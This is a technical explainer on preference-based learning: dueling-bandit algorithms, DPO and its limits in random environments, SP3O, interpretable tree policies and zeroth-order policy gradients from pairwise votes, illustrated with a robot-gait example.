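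A method that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists can still need fewer comparisons if it chooses opponents well. To eliminate gait D, the learner needs just one rival that clearly beats it, even if that rival is not the eventual winner. If the best gait beats D 51 per cent of the time but E beats it 90 per cent of the time, then by Hoeffding's bound, ten comparisons with E give as much confidence in eliminating D as 15,000 with the best gait. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) builds a procedure on such gaps between losing candidates. However, the learner first has to use some comparisons to find E.

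### Two dueling-bandit algorithms

The dueling bandit problem is to find the best of several options using only pairwise comparisons. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. After each answer, a dueling-bandit algorithm chooses the next pair to show.

Zoghi and colleagues' Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) gives every gait the benefit of the doubt. It keeps a table of wins, and for each pair it calculates an optimistic win rate

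u(i, j) = wins of i over j / n + √(α ln t / n)

where n is the number of times i and j have met, t is the total number of comparisons so far, and α is a constant above ½. A gait's rate against itself is fixed at ½. Each round has four steps:

1. List the gaits whose optimistic win rate is at least ½ against every other. These could still be the Condorcet winner.
2. Pick one of them at random as the champion, or any gait if the list is empty.
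3. As challenger, choose the gait with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion.
4. Show the pair and record the winner.

Suppose α = 0.51 and t = 100. If B has won 6 of 20 comparisons with A, its optimistic rate is 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64, so it could still be the champion. If it has won 18 of 60, its optimistic rate is 0.30 + 0.198 = 0.498, which is below ½, so the algorithm removes B from the list. Once every challenger's optimistic rate against the champion is below ½, step 3 picks the champion itself. The robot then uses that gait, and the owner has nothing to compare.

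In tests with 16, 32 and 64 rankers, RUCB was more accurate than the best earlier method after about a fifth as many comparisons. But these runs had simulated users, lasted up to 4.5 million comparisons and used α = 0.51. At that value, with eight candidates and 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee on the intervals starts only after about 10²⁴¹ comparisons. With α = 1 it starts after 3,840, but the intervals are wider and elimination is slower.

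Thompson sampling replaces optimism with chance. It draws a plausible set of win rates at random and acts as if they were true, so it tries an option about as often as that option might be the best. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, do this twice per round:

1. Calculate confidence bounds as in RUCB, and keep only the gaits that could beat the most others.
2. For each pair, draw a win rate from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the wins on each side plus one.
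3. As first gait, choose the one on the list that beats the most others in this draw.
4. Make fresh draws for all the others against the first gait. Ignore any that already beat it beyond reasonable doubt, and choose the one with the highest draw. The first gait takes part with a fixed rate of ½, so it may meet itself.
5. Show the pair and record the winner.

If A has beaten B in 14 of 20 comparisons, the draw favours B about 4 per cent of the time, so B still gets an occasional chance. The confidence bounds in step 1 are needed when the best policy wins only narrowly. Suppose gait 1 beats every other gait 50.1 per cent of the time, while gait 2 loses narrowly to gait 1 but always beats the rest. In a random draw, gait 1 wins only about half of its pairs and gait 2 wins nearly all of its pairs, so without the bounds the algorithm could keep choosing gait 2 for a long time.

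Double Thompson Sampling looks for a Copeland winner, so it also works when no gait beats all the others. According to *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016), an algorithm built for a Condorcet winner can fail in that case.

### Regret during use and the best policy at the end

Both algorithms try to keep regret low, which matters when people have to use the options while they are being tested. The regret of a comparison is usually defined as the average margin over 50 per cent by which the best gait would beat the two being compared. If the best gait beats X 90 per cent of the time and Y 55 per cent of the time, comparing it with X gives a regret of (0 + 0.40)/2 = 0.20, and comparing it with Y gives 0.025. But by Hoeffding's bound, ruling out X takes 10 comparisons, for a total regret of 2, while ruling out Y takes 600, for a total of 15. Close rivals therefore cause most of the regret,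 even though each comparison with them adds little.

This is the average version of regret. Strong regret counts only the worse of the two options. Weak regret counts only the better one, so weak regret is zero whenever the best gait is one of the pair. It suits a service that shows two answers and lets the user keep either.

A maker who pays judges to watch videos in a laboratory has a different aim, called best-policy identification. Bad walks in the laboratory harm nobody, every comparison costs the same, and only the final choice matters. Simple regret measures the quality of that choice as the difference in value between the best policy and the chosen one. An algorithm designed for low cumulative regret is not ideal for this aim, because it keeps returning to the current favourite when comparing another pair might be more informative.

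Methods for the two aims can share most of their steps. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses the same identification routine for both and changes only what follows it. To find the best option, the method stops once it reaches the required confidence. To keep weak regret low, it keeps the current champion in the comparisons. To keep strong regret low, it alternates further checks with rounds that compare the champion with itself. For choosing among eight gaits with a few hundred human answers, a plain tournament with early stopping is probably enough. The bandit algorithms are more useful when comparisons arrive continually from people already using the product.

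### Combining old comparisons with new ones

The maker may already have comparisons from its own engineers, who like fast walks more than customers do. Discarding these comparisons wastes information, but trusting them fully could select the wrong gait. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* with Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL). PSPL computes its own candidates from its current posterior over the task, but choosing from a fixed list is a special case.

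PSPL uses two numbers to describe the competence of the rater who supplied the old comparisons. The first, β, is how deliberately the rater chooses. At β = 0 the answers are random, and at very high β the rater always picks the trajectory they believe has the higher return. The second, λ, is how well the rater knows the true reward, which is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, such as speed and smoothness. The rater's weights differ from the true ones by random errors with a standard deviation of 1/λ, so a rater with high β and low λ chooses consistently but uses weights that may be far from the true ones.

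The method starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how the environment responds to actions. It updates this distribution with the old data, giving less weight to less competent raters. In each round it draws two hypotheses from the distribution, each covering both the rewards and the environment, and computes the best policy under each. It runs each policy once, asks a rater which trajectory is better, and updates the distribution with the answer. When the hypotheses differ a lot, the policies do too, so the method explores widely. After the last round it returns the best policy under the most probable hypothesis.

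Agnihotri and colleagues prove an upper bound on simple regret that holds with high probability. For A fixed candidates and K new comparisons, the bound is roughly proportional to √(A/K), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It also falls exponentially as the old data grows and the rater's skill approaches an expert's. For policies that act over many steps, the bound also grows with the number of states and the length of a run.

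In the fixed-list case, their analysis drops only the candidates that appeared in old comparisons and won none of them. This is safe only if the old data is plentiful. If the best gait has a win rate of 60 per cent, it has a 40 per cent chance of losing its only comparison and being dropped, but only about a 1 per cent chance of losing five in a row.

The experiments used two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, with simulated raters. PSPL had lower regret than the earlier methods in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2023). The comparison with *Dueling RL* is lopsided because its method cannot use existing preference data and received none. The comparison with the 2019 method is fairer because both methods started from the same data. PSPL stayed ahead when it assumed the wrong rater competence,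 which matters because λ is practically impossible to estimate from a single set of comparisons.

A third test took its old comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between AI-generated images. The new answers came from a mixture of two automatic quality scores, and each group of prompts took 100,000 rounds, too many for a panel of people to judge. PSPL ended with higher-scoring images than Dueling Posterior Sampling, though the same mixture graded them. The results support using old data as a starting point, but they don't show that a few hundred new human answers would correct a biased archive.

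Another reason for doubt is that the practical version of PSPL assumes old and new answers reflect the same rater's taste. If the engineers also answer the new questions, the method mostly learns more about the engineers' taste. The maker should ask customers the new questions and model their taste separately, which the method allows because it can handle several raters with different competence.

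### Different policies for different users

The three-gait cycle disappears if the maker can tell which group each owner belongs to. The maker can then give A to the first group, B to the second and C to the third, so all 100 owners get their favourite. Compared with shipping C to everyone, 60 owners are better off and the other 40 get C either way.

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as the type of user or room, and looks for a rule that uses this context to pick a candidate. Dudík and colleagues treat each complete rule as an option, so the earlier definitions of a winner, including the lottery, still apply. Six gaits and ten types of room give 6¹⁰ possible rules, or about 60 million. Comparing them one by one is impractical, but each answer about two gaits in a hallway is evidence about every rule that would use either gait there.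 Dudík and colleagues give methods for which the amount of data needed grows only with the natural logarithm of the number of rules, which here is about 18.

Most later algorithms need less data because they assume that how much a user likes an option is a weighted sum of known features, according to *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026). They also assume that each answer arrives before the next question, which is unrealistic when users reply the following day.

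*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) applies contextual choice to a language-model tutor that can adopt different personas. A language model played the students and compared the tutor's answers, and two of the researchers made some of the choices to check the model's judgements. Each question showed two different personas, so even a learner that knew a student's taste perfectly had to show the second-best one too. The researchers subtract this unavoidable loss before comparing methods. For a user whose favourite is far better than the rest, continued questions cause a large loss, so the robot's maker would do well to stop asking that owner early.

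## Training with gradients, and ways to recover a missing one

If a neural network controls the robot's gait and the owner has its weights, she can use her comparisons to train the network with gradients, not just to choose among finished gaits. Gradient-free updates usually need more judgements, so they are worth using only when gradient training is impossible or produces a worse gait.

### Fitting a reward model first

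The usual method has two stages. First, the learner fits a reward model to the comparisons by finding the predicted rewards that make the owner's choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards as if they were real. In the language-model version that Zhang and Ying describe, developers start from a pre-trained model and use an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the second stage.

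PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. It works with the advantage A of an action, which is how much better things turned out than expected from that state. It also tracks the ratio u between the action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. For each action it maximises

min(u × A, clip(u) × A)

where clip(u) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 2. Making the action 20 per cent more likely raises the score from 2 to 2.4, but making it 30 per cent more likely still gives 2.4. One batch of walks therefore gives the policy little reason to move far from what the robot has actually tried.

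A reward model's main advantage is that it can score walks the owner never sees. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots could learn from 700 comparisons because the model scored everything else they did. But according to Assmus and colleagues, a reward model takes more memory and computing, can overfit, and can make errors when the policy moves on to behaviour unlike what people compared. There is also no true reward to check the model against.

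### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it for language models and reported that, with almost no tuning, it performed similarly to or better than PPO-based training.

The method starts from a common training goal, which is to earn a high reward while paying a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. This is usually the model as it was before the training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

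π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. With the policy in training, π, in place of π*, the loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

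loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

where σ is the logistic function. The model can compute every probability in this loss, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and people prefer the first in 73 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. DPO then gives the first answer a probability of 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. If everyone prefers the first answer, the loss keeps falling as that answer's probability approaches 1, whatever β is. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that models trained this way tend to become nearly deterministic and lose variety in their answers.

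The derivation treats the whole answer as one action with a fixed reward. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that this doesn't hold when the policy chooses word by word, and repairs the argument. If each action leads to a certain next state, the best policy satisfies

β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

where V is the value of a state, including the penalty. When these equations are added up over a run, each V cancels against its neighbour until only the V of the starting state remains, as *2D-DPO* (2024) writes out step by step. Two runs from the same start share that term, so the loss keeps its form.

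The cancellation fails in a random environment. The policy has to act before it knows the next state, so the equation contains the average V over all the states that might follow. The difference between the V of the state the robot actually reached and this average is luck, and it remains at each step. DPO wrongly attributes this luck to the robot's actions. The brisk gait occasionally leads to a fall down the stairs, but it wins 66 per cent of comparisons with the cautious one, so DPO infers that its return is higher by 0.65, although its average return is lower. A reward model can attach a low reward to the fall itself, and reinforcement learning then weighs it by how often falls happen. Even so, the comparisons reveal little about how bad a fall is, because a run with a return of −5 loses almost as reliably as one with a return of −20.

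Plain text generation avoids the problem because the next state is the text so far plus the new word. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) notes that the problem remains when a language model consults a search engine. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) extends DPO to multi-step tasks, but only deterministic ones.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* applies another direct method to control tasks, training policies to score well on a measure of agreement with people's preferences. On recorded behaviour with real human labels, it matched or beat earlier preference-based methods.

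### Segment pairs without a reward model

SP3O also drops the reward model, but it allows for a random environment and for segments with different starting states. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy, which serves as the reference policy for this round, and cut its runs into segments.
2. Pair the segments at random and collect several votes on each pair.
3. Convert the share p of votes for the first segment into a difference in return, D = ln(p/(1 − p)).
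4. Update the policy several times on these pairs.

For step k of the first segment, let uₖ be the action's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the reference policy. Let vₖ be the corresponding ratio for the second segment, with the policy from just before the update in the numerator. The loss is minus the average over all pairs of

min(D × Πₖ uₖvₖ, D × Πₖ clip(uₖ) clip(vₖ))

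The ratios correct for the segments having come from an older policy. Both policies act in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel and the ratios can be computed without them. Suppose D is 2, the first segment has two actions with ratios of 1.1 and 1.3, and every vₖ is 1. The unclipped product is 2 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 2.86, and the clipped one is 2 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 2.64. The loss uses the smaller value, so making the second action more likely no longer improves it.

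Because D measures the size of a difference, SP3O can in principle avoid the brisk gait, but it needs a great many votes to do so. If a unanimous verdict from 50 judges counts as 49 to 1, the largest possible D is ln 49, or 3.9. The fall then counts as −3.9 instead of −20. The other nine walks in ten each return 1, so the brisk gait still beats the cautious one by 0.9 − 0.39 = 0.51.

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods on simulated robots, averaging over 100 random seeds. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh runs of the current policy. P3O is the method that SP3O generalises, and it compares complete runs. ZPG is Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order method, which compares a policy with a slightly altered copy. As the time horizon (the maximum length of a run) grew, the average reward per step changed as follows:

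| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | rose | rose | flat | fell |
| HalfCheetah | flat | fell | flat | fell |
| Swimmer | rose | fell | fell | fell |

At the longest horizon, SP3O beat the other methods on all three robots with at least one of its three segment lengths. Choosing the best length after seeing the results slightly overstates its advantage. The experiment also matched SP3O and DPO on viewing time rather than on the number of answers. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, online DPO received 45 pairs of runs per update, while SP3O with 20-step segments received 2,250 pairs, and a simulated judge voted 50 times on each pair. ZPG received only 25 pairs, because half of its runs came from the altered copy. The results are good evidence that segments make better use of viewing time in long tasks, but weaker evidence that gradients beat zeroth-order updates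 when the number of answers is limited.

In a test on GPT-J, a 2021 language model, the methods trained the model to produce less toxic text, as judged by an automatic toxicity detector. SP3O reduced toxicity more than online DPO for the same distance from the original model, and did about as well as P3O. With longer answers, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer updates, while the other two slowed down. Here SP3O used only the direction of each verdict, not the size of D.

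SP3O needs new judgements throughout training, so Assmus and colleagues recommend it only where feedback is easy to obtain, for example from an AI judge.

### Comparing runs at every step

Yu's method compares eight runs from the same state at each time step, turns the results into advantages, and feeds them into PPO's clipped update. An action's advantage is its run's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of other runs still going. If a run beats five others, ties with one and loses to one, the advantage of its current action is (5 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.57.

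The optional critic predicts the result of a comparison from the runs' current states and subtracts that prediction from the actual result. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so if the critic gives a run an 80 per cent chance of beating a rival, the expected result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A win then adds 0.4 and a loss subtracts 1.6. This reduces noise without changing the average update, provided the critic learns only from earlier batches. Letting a learned model supply the whole advantage worked badly. On HalfCheetah, that version learned fastest at first, then got steadily worse as the policy exploited the model's errors.

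Yu tested what the learner loses by seeing comparisons instead of numbers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives credit within the same groups and at the same steps, but uses numerical returns. PPO uses numerical rewards and a critic trained on them. The table also includes PPO with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. Each figure is an average final return over ten seeds:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
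|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,481 | 1,881 | 262 |
| Comparisons with critic | 2,196 | 2,114 | 258 |
| Reward model and PPO | 2,371 | 1,827 | 205 |
| GRPO, true returns | 1,622 | 1,914 | 252 |
| PPO, true rewards | 4,488 | 1,761 | 235 |

(PPO's LunarLander figure comes from a longer run of 3 million steps, in which comparisons also scored 262.)

Training on comparisons did not perform detectably worse than GRPO, which suggests that comparisons preserve most of the useful information in a group of returns. However, only the LunarLander results were close enough to establish that the two methods perform within 10 per cent of each other. Results on the other tasks varied too much between seeds. PPO's threefold lead on HalfCheetah can't come mainly from its use of numerical feedback, because GRPO uses it too. PPO's critic, which is trained on a reward at every step, is a more likely reason.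 The comparison critic closes about a quarter of the gap.

The reward model explained only about 70 per cent of the comparisons on LunarLander, against 99 per cent on HalfCheetah. Yu therefore advises checking this percentage before relying on a reward model.

Judging errors can greatly reduce performance without the critic. When a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, the LunarLander score fell from 262 to 70 without the critic but stayed at 259 with it. Errors confined to close pairs did almost no harm to either version. Both versions still favour whichever option wins most often, even if its average is lower. In a test with the same odds as the brisk gait, all 20 runs chose the option with the lower average, as did all 20 GRPO runs, because GRPO rescales returns within each group. Only the version with unscaled returns chose correctly. The method also requires eight runs from an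 identical starting state, which is hard to arrange outside a simulator.

### A test before giving up on gradients

Like the policy-gradient identity, all of these methods differentiate only the probability of the policy's own actions. A user can therefore apply them if she can compute the probability of the action taken and differentiate it with respect to the parameters. If she can't, she may still be able to train a related policy that meets this condition and convert it afterwards, or use a probability distribution over parameters instead of actions. None of these approaches helps customers of a closed model.

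Making the actions random can recover a missing gradient. Suppose the robot sets its knee torque to θ × tilt. With θ = 0.5 and a tilt of 4 degrees, it always applies a torque of 2. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 spreads the torques in a bell curve around 2. If the robot applies 2.3, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is (2.3 − 2) × 4 / 0.5² = 4.8. If the owner prefers the resulting walk, training increases θ.

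The user normally switches the noise off after training, as Assmus and colleagues did before testing their robots. This can lower the value, because a robot that trained with shaky legs may keep further from the stairs than a steady one needs to. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, prove that the value changes by at most

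L × √d × η

where η is the size of the noise, d is the number of action dimensions, and L measures how sensitive the return is to changes in the actions. Halving the noise halves this bound. But it also multiplies their bound on the amount of training data by 4 to 16, depending on how smooth the task is.

Random actions don't help with hard thresholds. If a robot steps whenever it tilts by more than 5 degrees, random actions can show whether stepping helps, but not whether to raise or lower the threshold.

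The user can soften a split by replacing its hard test with a probability of stepping, σ(tilt − c), where c is the threshold. When c is 5 degrees and the tilt is 5.5 degrees, the robot steps with probability 0.62, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to c is −0.38. If the owner prefers a walk in which the robot stepped, the update lowers the threshold and the robot steps earlier next time.

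Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft decision trees this way and reported that they equalled or beat neural networks. To recover an ordinary tree, the user makes each test a plain yes or no and keeps only the sensor reading with the largest weight. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes this procedure and cites Silva and colleagues as showing that it needn't reduce performance. Later experiments show that it often does. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found this when they hardened soft trees in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, as did Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) in *DiPRL* when they hardened softened programs made of nested if-then tests.

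| Task | Policy | Score while soft | Score once hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | tree | 500 | 128 |
| Pendulum | tree | −310 | −1,343 |
| DoorKey | program | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | program | 250 | −849 |
| Ant CrossMaze | program | 363 | −506 |

A soft policy can blend several behaviours, but hardening it leaves only one in each situation. At a tilt of 4.9 degrees, for example, the soft robot steps almost half the time, while the hard one never does. The softened programs also blend whole program structures, each with its own probability, and hardening keeps only the most likely one. With further training, the DoorKey program recovered to 0.66, but the Ant CrossMaze program reached only −224. Hardening may not lower scores on simple tasks, as the hardened CartPole program scored the maximum of 500.

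Hu and colleagues reduce the gap by hardening the program gradually during training. They penalise the entropy of the structure probabilities, which is high when many structures share the probability and zero when one has it all. The probability that hardening discards can't exceed this entropy, so at an entropy of 0.01 it discards at most 1 per cent. This guarantee covers the choice of structure but not the switch from soft to hard tests. Their programs scored 0.95 on DoorKey and 220 on Ant CrossMaze, averaged over three runs. The second score is still below the soft policy's 363.

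Marton and colleagues avoid conversion. Their tree uses hard tests whenever it acts, and only the gradient is calculated as if the tests were soft (a straight-through estimator). This makes the gradient approximate, but the user deploys the same tree that was trained. It scored 500 on CartPole and −323 on Pendulum, far better than the hardened trees, but on LunarLander it scored −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. A small tree may be too limited for that task. Training is also unstable because changing a test near the top sends many states down different branches. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also keeps the tree hard, and repeatedly refits it to follow a policy-gradient loss.

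**Training a network and copying it.** A neural network can learn from the owner's comparisons, and a tree or program can then be fitted to copy the network. Suppose the network outputs "stand still" at tilts of 3 and 4 degrees and "step" at 6 and 7. A tree-fitting algorithm finds the rule "step above 5 degrees" from these four examples. The network can label any number of states, so copying it requires no further human judgements.

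Copies make mistakes that lead the robot into states the original network never visited. VIPER, a widely used copying method, therefore collects the network's choices in states that the tree reaches. According to *SPOT* (2025), VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. The copies can still perform much worse than the original networks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, VIPER's trees scored 164 on LunarLander, compared with 283 for the network, and 0.55 on DoorKey, compared with 0.97.

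Larger trees help, but not on every task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 final branches, and its trees matched their teachers on most tasks but fell far short on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker. On LunarLander the tree beat its teacher, possibly because the teacher had overfitted. A tree that large is also hard to read, which removes one of the main reasons for using a tree.

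A small tree may do better without imitating the network. If the network weaves between the chairs, a tree with three tests can't reproduce the weaving and bumps into things, although it could have followed the wall safely. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) similarly warns that a small tree can waste its limited capacity on imitating a complex policy.

How often a copy agrees with its teacher is a poor guide to how much worse it performs. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) built a tree with 100 final branches that chose the same action as the network in 78.3 per cent of test states. Its choices in the other 21.7 per cent might be harmless alternatives or serious errors. A walking robot that copies 99 decisions out of 100 is still useless if the other one makes it fall down the stairs, so the user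 needs to run the robot's tree and compare its walks with the network's.

The fourth workaround keeps the hard rule but puts a distribution on its parameter, the threshold. Before each walk, the learner draws a threshold from a bell curve with a mean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, and the robot uses it throughout the walk. The learner then differentiates the log-probability of that draw with respect to the mean, and multiplies the result by +1 for a win or −1 for a loss to get the direction in which to move the mean. A draw of 5.8 gives a derivative of 0.8, so a win raises the mean. A draw of 4.5 gives −0.5, so a loss also raises it.

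This method doesn't require differentiating the policy, so it works for any tree or controller with numerical settings, though it can't add a new line to a program. After training, the user deploys the mean parameters. Montenegro and colleagues give the same kind of bound on the resulting change in value as for random actions, except that d is now the number of parameters. For equal noise and sensitivity, the factor √d is about 2.2 for a controller with 5 thresholds and 100 for a network with 10,000 weights, compared with 3.5 for random actions on a robot with 12 motors. The bound also assumes that the value changes gradually with the parameters, which may not hold for a hard rule if a tiny shift in one threshold decides whether the robot falls.

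Too much noise is also a problem during training. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that it could prevent a parameter-based method from learning well. Evolution strategies can also work with a distribution over parameters, so this workaround is close to a gradient-free method. For a handful of thresholds, it is probably the best of the four, because the robot trains with the same hard rule it will use afterwards.

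## Updating a policy from comparisons of small changes

The robot's owner can also judge a random change to the parameters directly. She runs the current gait and a copy with slightly different parameters, then moves the parameters towards the copy if she prefers its walk, or away from it if she prefers the original. This suits a network on a chip too small for backpropagation, as well as a controller with a few numerical settings.

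### The zeroth-order policy gradient

This is how ZPG, the zeroth-order policy gradient of Zhang and Ying, works. If θ is the current list of d parameters, each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1, with one entry per parameter, and form the changed policy θ + μv. The number μ is the distance between the two policies.
2. Run both policies N times and pair up their trajectories.
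3. Ask M judges which trajectory in each pair is better, and record the share p who prefer the one from the changed policy.
4. Convert each share into a difference in return by inverting the link function. For the Bradley-Terry model this gives ln(p/(1 − p)). The average of the N differences, D, estimates how much better the changed policy is.
5. Estimate the gradient as g = (d/μ) × D × v, and add α × g to the parameters, where α is the learning rate.

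A unanimous vote would imply an infinite difference, so ZPG limits how close p can come to 0 or 1.

To see why step 5 works, suppose a gait has two parameters, its value has the gradient (2, 1), and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). The value rises in this direction at a rate of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so moving a distance of 0.1 raises it by 0.2. For now, assume that each gait always produces the same walk, so the returns also differ by 0.2. The estimate is then (2/0.1) × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2).

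This estimate differs from the true gradient because one comparison gives information about only one direction. The direction at right angles, (0.8, −0.6), has a rate of 1 and gives the estimate (1.6, −1.2). The average of the two estimates is (2, 1), which is the true gradient. ZPG chooses its directions at random, not at right angles, but the average of the estimates over all random directions is also the gradient.

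When a policy has many parameters, testing one random direction gives very little information about the gradient. In a network with 6,000 weights, the slope along a typical random direction is only about 1 per cent of the steepest slope, so most of each change does nothing to improve the robot's walk.

### How large a change to test

In the example, a difference of 0.2 gives the changed gait a 55 per cent chance of winning a comparison. The owner would need about 270 votes for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. At a distance of 0.5, the difference is 1, the chance of winning is 73 per cent, and about a dozen votes are enough.

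The larger distance gives a less accurate estimate of the gradient's direction, because the value doesn't change linearly with distance. If the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the true difference at distance μ can differ from the linear prediction by up to μ². At a distance of 0.1 this is 0.01, or 5 per cent of the difference. At 0.5 it is 0.25, or 25 per cent. The error varies across directions, so the average estimate no longer points exactly along the gradient.

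A learner that can measure the value itself can avoid this problem by testing tiny changes. Tiny changes are impractical with votes, because the factor d/μ in step 5 also multiplies every error in D. With 100 judges, the share of votes is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which shifts D by about 0.2. At a distance of 0.1, the factor is 20, so the gradient estimate is off by 4, an error as large as the estimate itself. At a distance of 0.5, the factor is 4 and the error is about 0.9.

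Zhang and Ying therefore set μ² in proportion to 1/√M or H/√(dN), whichever is larger, where H is the length of a run. If the number of judges is the limiting factor, halving the size of the changes being tested requires 16 times as many judges.

### What the convergence bound covers

For a policy picked at random from T updates, Zhang and Ying prove that the expected squared length of the gradient is at most a constant times

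Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

The first term comes from searching in random directions. It shrinks as the number of updates, T, increases, and it grows with d because each direction captures a smaller part of the gradient.

The second term is a bias that comes from converting votes into differences in return. Only more votes per pair reduce it. Adding more pairs of trajectories doesn't help, because the conversion is nonlinear and errors in the vote shares don't cancel after it. For example, if the true share is 73 per cent and two panels report 63 and 83 per cent, the converted differences are 0.53 and 1.59, which average 1.06, while the true difference is 0.99.

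The third term is luck in the trajectories, which more pairs average out.

Doubling the number of parameters doubles the first term, quadruples the second and multiplies the third by 2.8. To keep all three fixed, T has to grow in proportion to d, M to d⁴ and N to d³, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to d⁸, apart from a logarithmic factor. Twice as many parameters would then require over 250 times as many votes. This is a worst-case upper limit, and experiments with thousands of parameters have succeeded with far fewer votes.

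A small gradient doesn't mean the policy is good, because ZPG, like other gradient methods, can get stuck at a poor solution. Zhang and Ying consider a local guarantee of a small gradient the best available without stronger assumptions.

Their second algorithm changes only a block of parameters at a time. It picks K parameters at random and moves each up or down by μ/√K. With K = 4, for example, each of the four parameters moves by μ/2. The block can be one layer of a network, which saves memory, and separate groups of judges can test several blocks at once. The bound has the same form as before, so it still depends on d. In experiments with a fixed number of judges, testing more blocks at once made learning faster but led to a worse final policy, because each pair received fewer votes.

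These experiments used a five-by-five grid on which an agent took 20 steps and the wind reversed each move with a probability of 40 per cent. The policy had 100 parameters. Every update used 1,000 pairs of runs, with 1,000 simulated judges voting on each pair:

| Method | Average return of the final policy |
|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 |
| Block version | 1.91 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 |
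| DPO | −4.13 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.09, which covers repeated runs of the finished policies but not repeated training, so the lead over the reward model is uncertain. The gap to DPO is much larger. It is consistent with DPO's tendency to reinforce actions that succeeded by luck in a random environment, although DPO was also kept close to a poor reference policy.

A second experiment used judges who were slightly more likely to spot the better run when it appeared in one viewing position than in the other. Cutting the panel from 1,000 judges to 100, fewer than the theory requires, lowered ZPG's final return only slightly, from 2.13 to 2.02. But the quality of ZPG's policy fluctuated more during training than that of the other methods, and the smaller panel increased the fluctuation.

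### Using only the majority vote

Step 4 of ZPG requires a known link function, and nobody knows the link function of a real judge. If each judge's chance of preferring the better walk started at 50 per cent and rose by 10 points for each unit of difference in return, a difference of 1 would produce a 60 per cent vote, which the logistic formula converts to 0.41. A difference of 4.9 would produce a 99 per cent vote, which converts to 4.6. ZPG would therefore more than halve the first difference and leave the second nearly unchanged. Its updates after these votes would still be in the right direction, but they would be the wrong size.

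*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids the conversion. It changes the parameters in a random direction v, runs both the original and the changed policy, and looks only at which one wins the majority of votes. If the changed policy wins, the method adds α × v to the parameters. Otherwise it subtracts α × v. A vote of 55 to 45 leads to the same step as a vote of 95 to 5. This works for any link function that rises with the difference in return and treats both options alike, because the better of two walks is then always more likely to get the majority.

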